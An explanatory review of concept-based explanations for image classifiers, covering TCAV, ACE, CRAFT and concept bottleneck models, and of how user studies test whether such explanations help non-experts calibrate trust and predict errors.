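# Do concept-based explanations help non-experts trust image classifiers appropriately and predict their errors?

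## What concept explanations are and how they are computed

Concept-based explanations, or concept explanations for short, describe how an image classifier behaves in terms of properties that a person can recognise and name, such as stripes, a white throat, a wheel or the colour red. They are part of explainable AI, which is research on making the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most earlier explanations of image classifiers worked with pixels, but Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) argue in *α-TCAV* that people reason in patterns, shapes and colours. Explanations in those terms should therefore suit people better, including those who have never trained a model. Knowing what a classifier responds to should also help them judge when to follow it and when it is about to go wrong. Whether this happens has to be tested by experiment, and the experiments are hard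 to judge without knowing what their participants saw.

A user can choose a concept, such as stripes, supply pictures of it, and measure how much it influences an existing classifier. An algorithm can instead find concepts by extracting recurring patterns from the classifier. Engineers can also build concepts into the model from the start.

### Classifiers, activations and pixels

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. The classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Training adjusts their internal settings using a large set of labelled examples. A common one is Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as zebra, police van and basketball.

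A network computes its label in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before into a new set of numbers, called its activations, and passes them on. The last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. For one image, the activations at a layer can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A single activation may not correspond to anything a person has a word for, but images that share something visible often land on the same side of that space. This regularity makes it possible to explain an ordinary network through concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, found that a simple classifier could pick out colours from the activations of every layer they examined, while its accuracy on objects and people rose in the later layers.

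The older kind of explanation is the saliency map, an image overlay that marks the pixels or regions that most influenced a prediction. In its basic form it rests on a derivative. If $h_k(x)$ is the score of class $k$ for image $x$, then

$$\frac{\partial h_k(x)}{\partial x_{a,b}}$$

measures how much the score changes when the pixel at position $(a,b)$ changes slightly. A program computes this for every pixel and colours the picture accordingly.

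A heatmap shows which region of an image influenced the label, but not which property of that region produced it. In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that an ImageNet network labelled "shovel". Their concept method traced the label to two patterns, which they interpreted as dirt and ski pants. Dirt is common in photographs of shovels, and people tend to wear ski pants when they shovel snow off a driveway, so the mistake makes some sense.

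Kim and colleagues also tested whether people could read saliency maps. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see whether they relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at saliency maps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the model. Workers got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and they were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This result counts against saliency maps, but it doesn't show that concept explanations work better for people, because the workers never saw any. Only the researchers assessed the concept scores, by checking them against the networks' accuracy.

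### TCAV: measuring a concept that the user supplies

Kim and colleagues proposed a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They wanted it to require little or no machine-learning expertise and to work on any trained network with any concept a user chooses. For example, a user could test whether stripes matter to the label "zebra".

The user first collects pictures that show the concept, here various striped objects, and a second set of random pictures. The striped pictures, called the probe dataset, need not come from the network's training data. In one test, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine.

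Next, the user picks a layer $l$ and runs both sets of images through the network up to that layer, which gives the activations $f_l(x)$ for each image $x$. The user then trains a linear classifier on these activations to find a flat boundary with most of the striped images on one side and most of the random images on the other. The concept activation vector (CAV), $v_C^l$, is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the striped side. Activations move in this direction as an image becomes more striped, as represented in the network.

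A direction in the activations need not have any effect on the label, so the third step measures the effect. Let $h_{l,k}$ stand for the remainder of the network, which turns the activations at layer $l$ into the score for class $k$. For each zebra picture the method computes a directional derivative, the rate at which the zebra score changes when the activations move a tiny step along the CAV:

$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\lim_{\epsilon\to 0}\frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v_C^l)-h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon}=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

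The right-hand side is easy to compute. In a layer with only three units, the CAV might be $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. If the gradient of the zebra score for one photograph is $(0.5,\,-0.2,\,0.1)$, the dot product is $0.30-0.16+0=0.14$, so a step towards "striped" raises the score. For a second photograph with gradient $(0.2,\,-0.4,\,0.3)$, the dot product is $0.12-0.32+0=-0.20$, so the same step lowers the score.

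The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which the value is positive. If the user has $n_k$ images of class $k$, and the derivative is above zero for $n_k^{+}$ of them, then

$$\text{TCAV score}=\frac{n_k^{+}}{n_k}.$$

With 100 zebra photographs, 78 of them positive, the score is 0.78.

The 78% measures how consistently stripes raise the zebra score, not how strongly, because the formula keeps only the sign of each derivative, a limitation that Schnoor and colleagues stress. A concept that raises the score slightly in 78 of 100 pictures therefore ranks above one that raises it enormously in 60. A user who sees two bars on a chart will naturally mistake the longer bar for the stronger influence. The number also doesn't mean that stripes account for 78% of the zebra score, or that the classifier is right 78% of the time.

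A concept score of 0.78 also means little until the user compares it with something. A linear classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even random ones, so the method always produces a vector and a concept score. The gradients for a hundred zebra photographs may well be similar, since each describes what would raise the classifier's zebra score. If they are, any vector will point either broadly with most of them or broadly against them, so one meaningless vector can get a concept score of 0.9 and another 0.1. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) notes that the expected concept score for random image patches is still 0.5, because the direction raises the class score as often as it lowers it.

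Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5. A common variant compares the scores with those of random CAVs instead. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes training 30 CAVs with the same concept pictures and different random sets, training further CAVs on one random set against another, and accepting the concept only if the two groups of scores differ in a Welch's t-test at $p<0.01$.

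Suppose, with invented numbers, that the 30 stripe scores average 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and 30 random CAVs average 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The test statistic is

$$t=\frac{0.78-0.51}{\sqrt{0.05^2/30+0.20^2/30}}\approx 7.2$$

and stripes pass easily. Had the stripe scores averaged 0.60 with a spread of 0.20, $t$ would be about 1.7 and the user would have to drop the concept.

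In one layer of a widely used network, Kim and colleagues got an implausibly high score for "dotted" on the zebra class, which the significance test ruled out. The concepts that passed the test were mostly sensible, such as red for fire engines and stripes for zebras, but "female" was also highly relevant to the class "apron", which suggests a gender stereotype. A significant score can still depend on which random pictures were drawn. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) analyses this instability.

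The user sees only a concept name, a class name and a number between 0 and 1, usually next to the numbers for a few other concepts.

### Concepts that an algorithm discovers

TCAV can only score concepts that someone thought to test. A user who doesn't suspect that basketball jerseys affect a classifier's predictions won't collect pictures of jerseys. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) raised this objection in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* and proposed ACE, an algorithm that needs only a trained classifier and some images of one class.

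ACE first splits images into segments of different sizes, so that small segments can capture textures and colours and larger ones can capture parts and whole objects. The original experiments used 50 training images per class and split each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, which gave 7,250 segments per class. ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty area with grey, and records the activations the segment produces at a late layer. It then groups segments with similar activations using k-means, a standard procedure that places a chosen number of centres (here 25) and assigns every point to the nearest one. It keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards groups that are too small or whose segments come from only a few images. Grass that fills one photograph of a police van, for instance, should not count as a concept of police vans. Each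 remaining group serves as a set of concept images for TCAV, which ranks the groups by score.

The user sees small collages in order of importance, each showing a few segments from one unnamed group and the photographs they came from. For police vans, the top groups included segments that Ghorbani and colleagues recognised as tyres and the police logo. For basketball, the most important group showed players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked, so the network had learned a pattern that holds in the photographs but has little to do with what a basketball is.

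The discovered concepts depend on the software's default settings or the operator's choices. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built on ACE, sorts the segments into 10 groups by default where the original used 25, uses a different layer of the network, and lets the user change these settings. The grouping also reflects which segments the network represents similarly, and a person might group them differently. For one class, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny ocean surfaces as separate concepts with similarly high scores.

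The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) divides the methods for extracting concepts into clustering, as in ACE, and matrix factorisation. The second approach drops the requirement that each piece of an image belong to exactly one group. CRAFT, the method behind the shovel example, works this way. It takes random rectangular crops of many images and stacks their activations into a table $A$, with one row per crop and one column per unit of the layer. It then looks for two much smaller tables whose product comes close to the original:

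$$A\approx UW^{\mathsf T},\qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activations that recurs across the crops, and that pattern is the discovered concept. Each row of $U$ lists how much of every concept one crop contains. Take a layer of three units and two concepts with patterns $(2,0,1)$ and $(0,3,1)$. A crop with the amounts 1.5 and 0.5 has the activations

$$1.5\,(2,0,1)+0.5\,(0,3,1)=(3,\;1.5,\;2).$$

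In practice, the algorithm starts from the sum on the right and has to find both the patterns and their amounts at once, so the match is approximate. No entry can be negative, so a crop is always represented as a sum of concepts, never as one concept minus another. This is much of the reason people can make sense of the result.

CRAFT also replaces the TCAV score as the measure of importance. It multiplies the amounts in $U$ by random factors $M$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to obtain a new class score $Y$. The importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index, a quantity that Fel and colleagues borrow from sensitivity analysis:

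$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\!\left[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The numerator is the average variation in the score when only the factor of concept $i$ changes and the factors of all other concepts stay fixed. Unlike the TCAV score, this reflects magnitude. When a concept seems to mix several things, the method can take the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer, where those things may still be separate.

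CRAFT shows users the image crops in which each concept is strongest, a ranking of the concepts by importance and, for any particular photograph, one heatmap per concept. The heatmap shows where the concept appears, and the crops suggest what it is. These explanations improved people's predictions of a classifier in two of the three scenarios that Fel and colleagues tried. People still have to interpret the crops, because the network represents a concept only as a column of numbers. The researchers chose the name "ski pants", for example, after looking at one set of crops.

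CRAFT, the method of Fel and colleagues, selects images by the label the network gave them, whereas ACE starts from images that truly belong to the class. Images the network misclassifies can therefore shape CRAFT's concepts. For example, if a network labels wolves in summer as huskies, those photographs enter CRAFT's husky set but not ACE's.

### Concept bottleneck models

Both TCAV and the discovery methods describe a network that somebody trained without any concepts in mind. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older design in which the concepts are part of the computation. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The first, $g$, turns an image into a list of concept values, and the second, $f$, turns that list into a label:

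$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)=f(g(x))$$

The label depends on the image only through the list. Training such a model requires pictures with both concept and class labels, which is expensive. For their bird classifier, Koh and colleagues used 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Their best CBM got the species wrong 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for a comparable ordinary network. On knee X-rays, CBMs using ten clinical concepts did as well as an ordinary network or slightly better.

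What a CBM adds is intervention. A user who sees that the model has a concept wrong can change its value, and $f$ recomputes the label. Take a made-up model for two sparrow species, A and B, with three concepts and the rule

$$s=2.0\times\text{striped chest}+1.0\times\text{white throat}-1.5\times\text{warm eyebrow},$$

where the label is A if $s$ is above zero and B otherwise. A bird of species A sits in the shade. The first part of the model outputs 0.1 for the striped chest, 0.9 for the white throat and 0.8 for the warm-coloured eyebrow, so $s=0.2+0.9-1.2=-0.1$ and the label is B. The user can see the stripes and sets "striped chest" to 1. Now $s=2.0+0.9-1.2=1.7$ and the label flips to A. If the model converts $s$ into a probability with the usual logistic function, its probability for species A goes from 48% to 85%.

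The mechanism doesn't check the user's corrections, so somebody who mistakes a shadow for a stripe can just as easily flip a correct label. Koh and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating the user with an oracle that always supplied the annotated value. With this oracle, correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error on a four-level severity scale from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird images, accuracy didn't rise much until the oracle had corrected several groups of attributes. Koh and colleagues rightly call the bird results optimistic. The "true" concepts came from a majority vote within each species (if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets black wings), so the oracle sometimes corrected towards the typical bird instead of the one in the picture. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues,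 2026) later tested the same mechanism with real users.

The training method also affects whether a correction helps. Engineers can train $g$ and $f$ separately, train $g$ first and then fit $f$ to its outputs, or train both at once. Joint training minimises the label error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ very low for the X-rays, the numbers in the bottleneck matched the concepts they were meant to represent less closely, and replacing them with the true values made predictions slightly worse. The separately trained version gained most from a full set of corrections, because its $f$ had learned from true concept values.

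When a user intervenes, they edit a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Setting "swelling" to its true value can improve the model's diagnosis, even though treating the swelling would not change the arthritis.

TCAV offers no equivalent. A CAV is a direction along which the network's activations tend to vary with a concept, but moving the activations along it may change other things too, and Koh and colleagues note that there is no clear way to alter one concept alone. Linear probes on their ordinary bird network also got about 9% of the concept values wrong, compared with 3% for the CBMs. The two families have since become less distinct. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) lists several techniques that convert an ordinary trained network into a CBM, and also warns of information leakage,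 in which information other than the named concepts passes through the bottleneck.

### Explaining a class and explaining an image

Ghorbani and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which cover a whole class or model, from local ones, which cover a single prediction. For someone deciding whether to believe a label, this difference probably matters more than the choice of algorithm.

A TCAV score is computed for a whole class, so it doesn't vary from image to image. The score of 0.78 for stripes and zebras is the same for every photograph the classifier labels "zebra", including the one of a striped sofa, so the score alone can't help the user spot that error. The user has to reason that the classifier responds to stripes and that the object has stripes but no legs, so the label may be wrong. People can make such inferences. For example, someone who knows that jerseys drive the label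 "basketball" has reason to expect trouble with a ball on an empty court. But this only works if the user understands that the score describes a tendency.

Class-level scores can reveal a kind of error, though. Kim and colleagues examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina on a scale from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade had a fairly high TCAV score for grade 1, and the model often graded mild cases (grade 1) as moderate (grade 2). The eye doctor they consulted said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1. She learned something useful about the model from the score, but could not use it to predict which patients the model would misgrade.

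TCAV explains classes rather than individual images partly by choice. It computes a separate derivative for every image but keeps only the count of positive ones. Wenkmann and Garreau mention two later variants, CAVLI and Visual-TCAV, that explain individual images. CRAFT explains both classes and individual images.

A CBM's concept list is always specific to the image. In the bird study by Bogani and colleagues, participants saw a photograph of a sparrow, the predicted species and six boxes with concept names, blue for detected and grey for not detected. If "striped chest" is grey but the chest in the photograph plainly has stripes, the user has a reason to doubt the predicted species. However, a model can miss the stripes and still predict the right species because the other five concepts outweigh the error, in which case a suspicious user may reject a correct answer. It can also get all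 six concepts right and the species wrong, since six attributes do not fully determine a species, and then the user sees no error in the list.

### Who counts as a non-expert

All of this assumes that the user can see whether the chest has stripes. The term "non-expert" leaves this unclear, because someone with no training in machine learning may still know the subject of the images well. A person using a bird-identification app and a dermatologist using a classifier for skin lesions probably both have no such training. But the dermatologist can often judge the label herself and check concepts that mean nothing to most people, while the app user relies on the app because he cannot judge the label.

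Researchers use "non-expert" and related terms to describe either a person's machine-learning expertise or their knowledge of the task. Kim and colleagues aim at users with little or no machine-learning expertise, a group that includes their eye doctor. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues compared machine-learning experts with "laymen", people with no particular knowledge of computer vision. Koh and colleagues expected "domain experts", people who know medicine or birds, to make the interventions. Here a non-expert is a person without machine-learning training, who may or may not know the task, depending on the study.

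Even within one task, a person can have one of the two kinds of knowledge without the other. Koh and colleagues suggest that intervention is most useful where the concepts are easier to identify than the label, as with wing colour and species. Someone who can't tell a Savannah sparrow from a Le Conte's sparrow can still see what the bird's chest looks like. But if the explanation for a knee X-ray is "joint space narrowing: no", someone who has never studied one can't check whether that is right.

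## How researchers test whether an explanation helps

Being able to check part of an explanation, such as whether a bird's chest has stripes, does not necessarily make someone better at using the classifier. Researchers use very different tests of whether an explanation helps. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the possible tests into three levels. In application-grounded evaluation, people do the real task in its real setting, such as doctors diagnosing patients with the system's help. In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal property of the explanation, such as how few concepts it contains, as a proxy for its quality.

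Tests further down this list are cheaper to run but rest on more assumptions. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend functional tests mainly for types of explanation that have already worked with people, and they consider it an open problem which simple tests predict success in which real applications. Studies with online workers usually belong to the middle level, which covers a wide range of tasks.

### The tasks, from recognition to decision

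The easiest task is recognising a concept. A participant looks at a collage of image segments and names what they share, or picks out a picture that doesn't belong. If people can't do this, a concept explanation is unlikely to help them. But success doesn't show that they understand the classifier, since someone can recognise basketball jerseys without realising that jerseys push the classifier towards the label "basketball".

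In output prediction, the participant guesses which label the model will give, whether or not that label is right. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this forward simulation. They also describe a counterfactual version, in which the participant says how the input would have to change for the model to give a different label. Output prediction tests knowledge of the model more directly, but participants can score well without understanding the model. If a bird classifier is right 90% of the time, an ornithologist who ignores the explanation and always names the true species will correctly predict 90% of its outputs.

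Error prediction closes that loophole, since the participant has to judge whether the model's label for a given image will be, or is, wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, describe why this is harder. Let $f(x)$ be the true label of image $x$ and $g(x)$ the model's label. The model makes an error when

$$z(x)=\mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq g(x)]$$

equals 1. To judge $z$, a person needs to know something about both $f$ and $g$, and most explanations come from $g$ alone. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that explanations can improve output prediction by themselves, but can improve error prediction only if the person brings some knowledge of the task. Their argument assumes that a person's understanding stays fixed, so it doesn't rule out that people learn from feedback where a model tends to fail.

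In a bias discovery test, participants try to identify which image attributes a model relies on, including ones it should ignore. Researchers can grade the answers only if they know the truth, so they often train a model with a deliberate bias. Kim and colleagues ran a test of this type with captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. Each worker did six tasks, one for every combination of three classes and two saliency methods, with four images and their saliency maps in each. The two methods never both conveyed the right answer. Saliency maps were the only explanations the workers saw, so the paper that introduced TCAV did not test whether non-experts can use TCAV scores.

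Someone who succeeds at bias discovery may still not recognise the images on which the bias produces a wrong label.

The most demanding task is making decisions with the model. The participant sees an image, the model's label and perhaps an explanation, then gives their own answer. This comes closest to actual use, but the score depends on the person's skill, the model's accuracy and the quality of the explanation, so a poor score doesn't show which one caused it. A good score can also mislead. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), a study of language models, points out that participants who can check an answer themselves don't need the explanation, so comparing explanations becomes meaningless. In that experiment, participants who said they knew the answer had to give it before they saw the AI's.

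### Trust, reliance and caught errors

Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire, such as by rating the sentence "I trust this AI" from 1 to 5. Reliance is how often they follow the model's predictions. More of either isn't always better, because people can trust a poor model or follow a wrong prediction. Reliance is appropriate when people follow right predictions and reject wrong ones. The name of a measure doesn't always make clear what a study measured. For example, "justified trust" and "utility score" can both refer to how well people predict a model's behaviour.

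Even a direct count of correct judgements may not show how well people distinguish a classifier's correct labels from its wrong ones. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and three people each decide whether to accept the label for each image.

| | Right labels accepted (of 80) | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Correct judgements (of 100) | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
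| Person A | 76 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| Person B | 66 | 6 | 80 | 70% |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | 0% |

A judges the model correctly 76 + 4 = 80 times and B 66 + 14 = 80 times. They have the same overall accuracy, as does someone who never looks at the images. In general, if the model's accuracy is $p$, and a person accepts a share $a$ of its right labels and rejects a share $r$ of its wrong ones, then

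$$\text{overall accuracy}=p\,a+(1-p)\,r.$$

When the model is right 80% of the time ($p=0.8$), the ability to catch errors counts for only a fifth of the result, and this share shrinks as the model improves. A study of error prediction therefore has to report $a$ and $r$ separately.

But B also rejects 14 correct labels, while A rejects 4. If missing an error does more harm than rejecting a correct label, as it probably would with skin cancer, B is the safer user. An explanation that made B behave like A would raise reliance from 72 accepted labels to 92 and leave overall accuracy unchanged, but B would accept 10 more wrong labels.

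### Team accuracy and what to compare it with

Team accuracy is the accuracy of the final decisions people make with a model's help. Researchers compare it with the accuracy of the person alone and of the model alone. If a person is right 60% of the time, the model 80% and the two together 75%, the model has helped the person, but the person would have done better by accepting every label the model gave. Chen and colleagues use the term "complementary performance" only when the team is more accurate than both the person and the model alone.

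Catching a model's errors doesn't guarantee that the person and model together will be more accurate than the model alone. With only two possible labels, rejecting one means choosing the other, so A and B both reach a team accuracy of 80%, the same as the model's. With 200 bird species, a person who rejects a label still has to name the right one, so team accuracy could be anywhere from 76% to 80% for A and from 66% to 80% for B.

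In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) ran a randomised trial in which 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs, some with a model's help. Workers without help were off by 10.0 years on average, and the model alone by 8.5. Workers who saw the model's prediction were off by 8.4 years, and those who also saw a saliency map by 8.0.

Workers who saw the AI's prediction with a saliency map had an error two years lower than those who guessed unaided. Most of that gain came from the prediction, and the maps added no significant improvement. Had the researchers compared the maps only with unaided guessing, they could have credited the explanations with the whole gain. A group shown maps that highlighted random spots away from the face had an error of 8.7 years, which didn't differ significantly from the errors of the other groups that saw predictions.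 Another group saw no maps, but its AI had a name, Pat, and a picture. Its error was 8.0 years, the same as with the real maps. The study could detect differences of about one year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. It tested saliency maps rather than concept explanations, but studies of concept explanations need the same kinds of control.

The choice of comparison group determines what a study can conclude:

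- A group without any help shows whether the model and its explanation together are useful.
- A group that sees only the label shows whether the explanation adds anything.
- Example images show whether people need the concepts, or whether a few pictures with the model's labels would do as well. In bias discovery, the model's outputs alone can serve as a similar baseline.
- Saliency maps show whether concepts work better than highlighted pixels.

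Including random explanations in an experiment is useful because people may respond to the mere presence of an explanation. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) warns that experiments with explanations that misrepresent the model may measure only a placebo effect. Asking people to rate the explanations does little to rule this out. When Chu and colleagues asked workers how understandable and reasonable the explanations were, random maps scored 4.71 out of 7 and real ones scored 5.37.

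A study also needs enough images that the model gets wrong. If a classifier is 95% accurate and each participant sees 24 randomly chosen images, a participant will see about one error on average and has a 29% chance of seeing none, which is too few to measure error prediction. Researchers therefore often include more errors than the model would normally make, but this makes the model look less reliable than it is, and participants may become more suspicious of it. They may then catch a larger share of its errors in the experiment than they would in everyday use.

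### Do simple tasks and ratings predict real decisions?

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether output prediction and questionnaires, which are easy to run, indicate which explanation leads to better decisions. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI, right 75% of the time, that decided whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on a plate. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI treated as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. The ingredient list resembles a concept explanation, although the researchers wrote the AI's behaviour themselves and did not extract concepts from a trained network.

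In the first experiment, 183 online workers saw the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed example plates or ingredients, worse than the 75% they would have scored by always giving the true answer. They trusted the AI slightly more with example plates (3.55 on a five-point scale, versus 3.40 with ingredients), and 62% said they would prefer to use that version.

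In the second experiment, 102 other workers decided about the fat content themselves. This time 63% preferred the ingredients, reversing the preference in the first experiment, and stated trust was 3.68 with ingredients and 3.44 with examples. Yet when the AI was wrong, workers answered correctly 63% of the time with examples and only 48% with ingredients. When it was right, their accuracy was similar, 78% with examples and 81% with ingredients. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two explanations, much as with persons A and B.

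So people caught fewer errors with the version they trusted more, which the prediction task had not revealed. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can skip it and follow the AI. Workers in the first experiment had rated the ingredient lists as more mentally demanding, which fits this account. A follow-up study also fits it. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, as in the prediction task, perhaps because talking made them pay more attention to the explanations.

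In the same experiment, workers without the AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only its recommendation 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. Explanations seem to have helped, but workers who saw them still did no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. The evidence for the increase from 68% to 74% is also weaker than it looks. Only 19 people were in the recommendation-only group, and the reported statistics suggest that the test treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from only 84 people. The evidence for the difference in caught errors is stronger, because the same 65 people used both explanations. Buçinca and colleagues also report that they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

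The study of meals shows that a higher trust rating, or equal scores on a prediction task, can't replace a count of the errors people catch. But one study can't establish that output prediction always misleads.

### Language models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, which limits how many explanation methods a study can compare. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) replaced the human participants with large language models. The classifiers in the study work on text rather than images. They sort short biographies by occupation, for example, or film reviews into "positive" and "negative".

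The language model first reads a description of the task, which may include the important concepts for each class, such as "healthcare, hospital, surgery" for surgeons. It may then receive example texts with the classifier's labels and the concepts behind them. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for new texts. It sees no explanations for these texts, because an explanation could give the label away. The score is the share of labels it predicts correctly. The researchers could run this output prediction test in 24,560 settings for about seven dollars.

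Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, ranked first overall. Two older techniques, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation. Three language models produced similar rankings, which makes the result more stable, but the models could easily share tendencies that people don't have.

Poché and colleagues rely mainly on one study for evidence that language models can stand in for people. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human experiment using seven language models. The task was to predict whether an app would judge a driver to be over the alcohol limit or a chemical to be safe, after seeing explanations that gave either a cause or a change that would have altered the outcome. The two best models matched 6 of the 9 statistical results from the human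 experiment. They did best on the prediction questions, which is somewhat encouraging for ConSim, and worst on confidence. But the experiment involved neither concepts nor images, and Poché and colleagues concede that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reproduced the broad ranking but found that explanations changed the language models' predictions very little. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so always giving the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, a language model given only the task and the class names scored above 70%, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. This may be because the same texts were hard for both to classify.

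The original experiments tried to prevent such shortcuts by replacing class names with codes such as "Class_0". Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a sham explanation that revealed which class each code stood for. It beat every real method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. The researchers used fairly small language models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones might make better use of explanations. They advise including such a sham explanation as a baseline and testing on a larger share of the classifier's errors, where knowing the right answer is no longer enough to predict the classifier's label.

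## Can people recognise and name the concepts?

Most user studies of concept explanations test only the easiest task, recognising a concept. Participants in these studies never predict a label or judge whether one is wrong.

In an intruder test, the participant sees several images, all but one from the same concept, and picks the odd one out. With six images, guessing is right 17% of the time. In a matching test, the participant sees a new image with one region highlighted and picks the collage the region belongs with. With five collages, guessing is right 20% of the time. In a naming test, people describe a collage in a word or two. No answer counts as wrong, so there is no chance level, and researchers measure how much people agree.

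### Near-perfect scores in the first experiments

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced these tests for discovered concepts when they evaluated ACE, their algorithm for grouping image segments. Thirty people answered 30 intruder questions with six images each. Half the questions used ACE's concepts and half used concepts labelled by hand in an existing dataset. Participants found the intruder 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with the hand-labelled ones.

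In a second experiment, 30 participants saw two sets of four segments and chose the more meaningful set. One set came from a single concept, and the other was chosen at random from the same class. Participants chose the concept set 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then described that set in one word. On average, 56% of them used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

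These naming figures are less reassuring than the intruder scores. For one collage, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". Both answers are sensible, but a user who thinks the classifier responds to people would expect it to work on a photo of somebody from behind, while one who thinks it responds to faces would not.

An intruder score also depends heavily on where the intruder comes from. A wheel stands out among patches of fur even if the patches don't form a sensible concept. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version in which the intruder came from another concept of the same class, so the 73 participants, who included both machine-learning experts and laypeople, couldn't spot it just by noticing a different kind of object.

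*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (De Santis, Bich and colleagues, 2025) used intruder questions to evaluate a concept bottleneck model that learns its own concepts instead of using labelled ones. Each of 72 users answered 18 questions, half about this model and half about BotCL, an earlier model of the same type. Each intruder question showed five images. In another task, users saw four images of a concept and picked a fifth to complete the set, with wrong options taken from the same model's other concepts. They could also answer "none", which counted as a mistake.

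Users did better with the new model, by up to 25% on the intruder questions and up to 64% on completing the set, though the typical differences were presumably smaller. Their descriptions of its concepts also agreed more. The users were mostly men in their twenties whose expertise ranged from low to high, so the results aren't specific to non-experts.

A weakness of intruder tests is that users can answer correctly with different ideas of what the other images have in common. In one sample question from this study, the intruder was the only bird among the five images and also the only animal with a black coat. One user may choose it because it is a bird and another because of its coat.

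### Telling the concepts of one class apart

Matching is harder, because the participant has to apply a concept to a new image and choose between several plausible concepts. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) used matching to compare ACE with a newer method called MCD and with HU-MCD, their own revision of MCD. The results cover 41 people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and exclude anyone who matched fewer than 20% of the images correctly. Each person saw 15 images, five per method, and matched each image to one of five collages from the same class. They also marked the collages they found recognisable and described those in one or two words.

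To measure agreement, the researchers turned each description into a list of numbers, with similar values for words used in similar ways. They then calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of descriptions, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the concepts are good, different people's descriptions of the same concept should score high, and descriptions of different concepts from one class should score low.

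Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, ran nearly the same experiment with 58 participants and their own method in place of HU-MCD.

| Study | Method | Correct matches | Concepts rated recognisable | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues | HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| | ACE | 43% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| | MCD | 31% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
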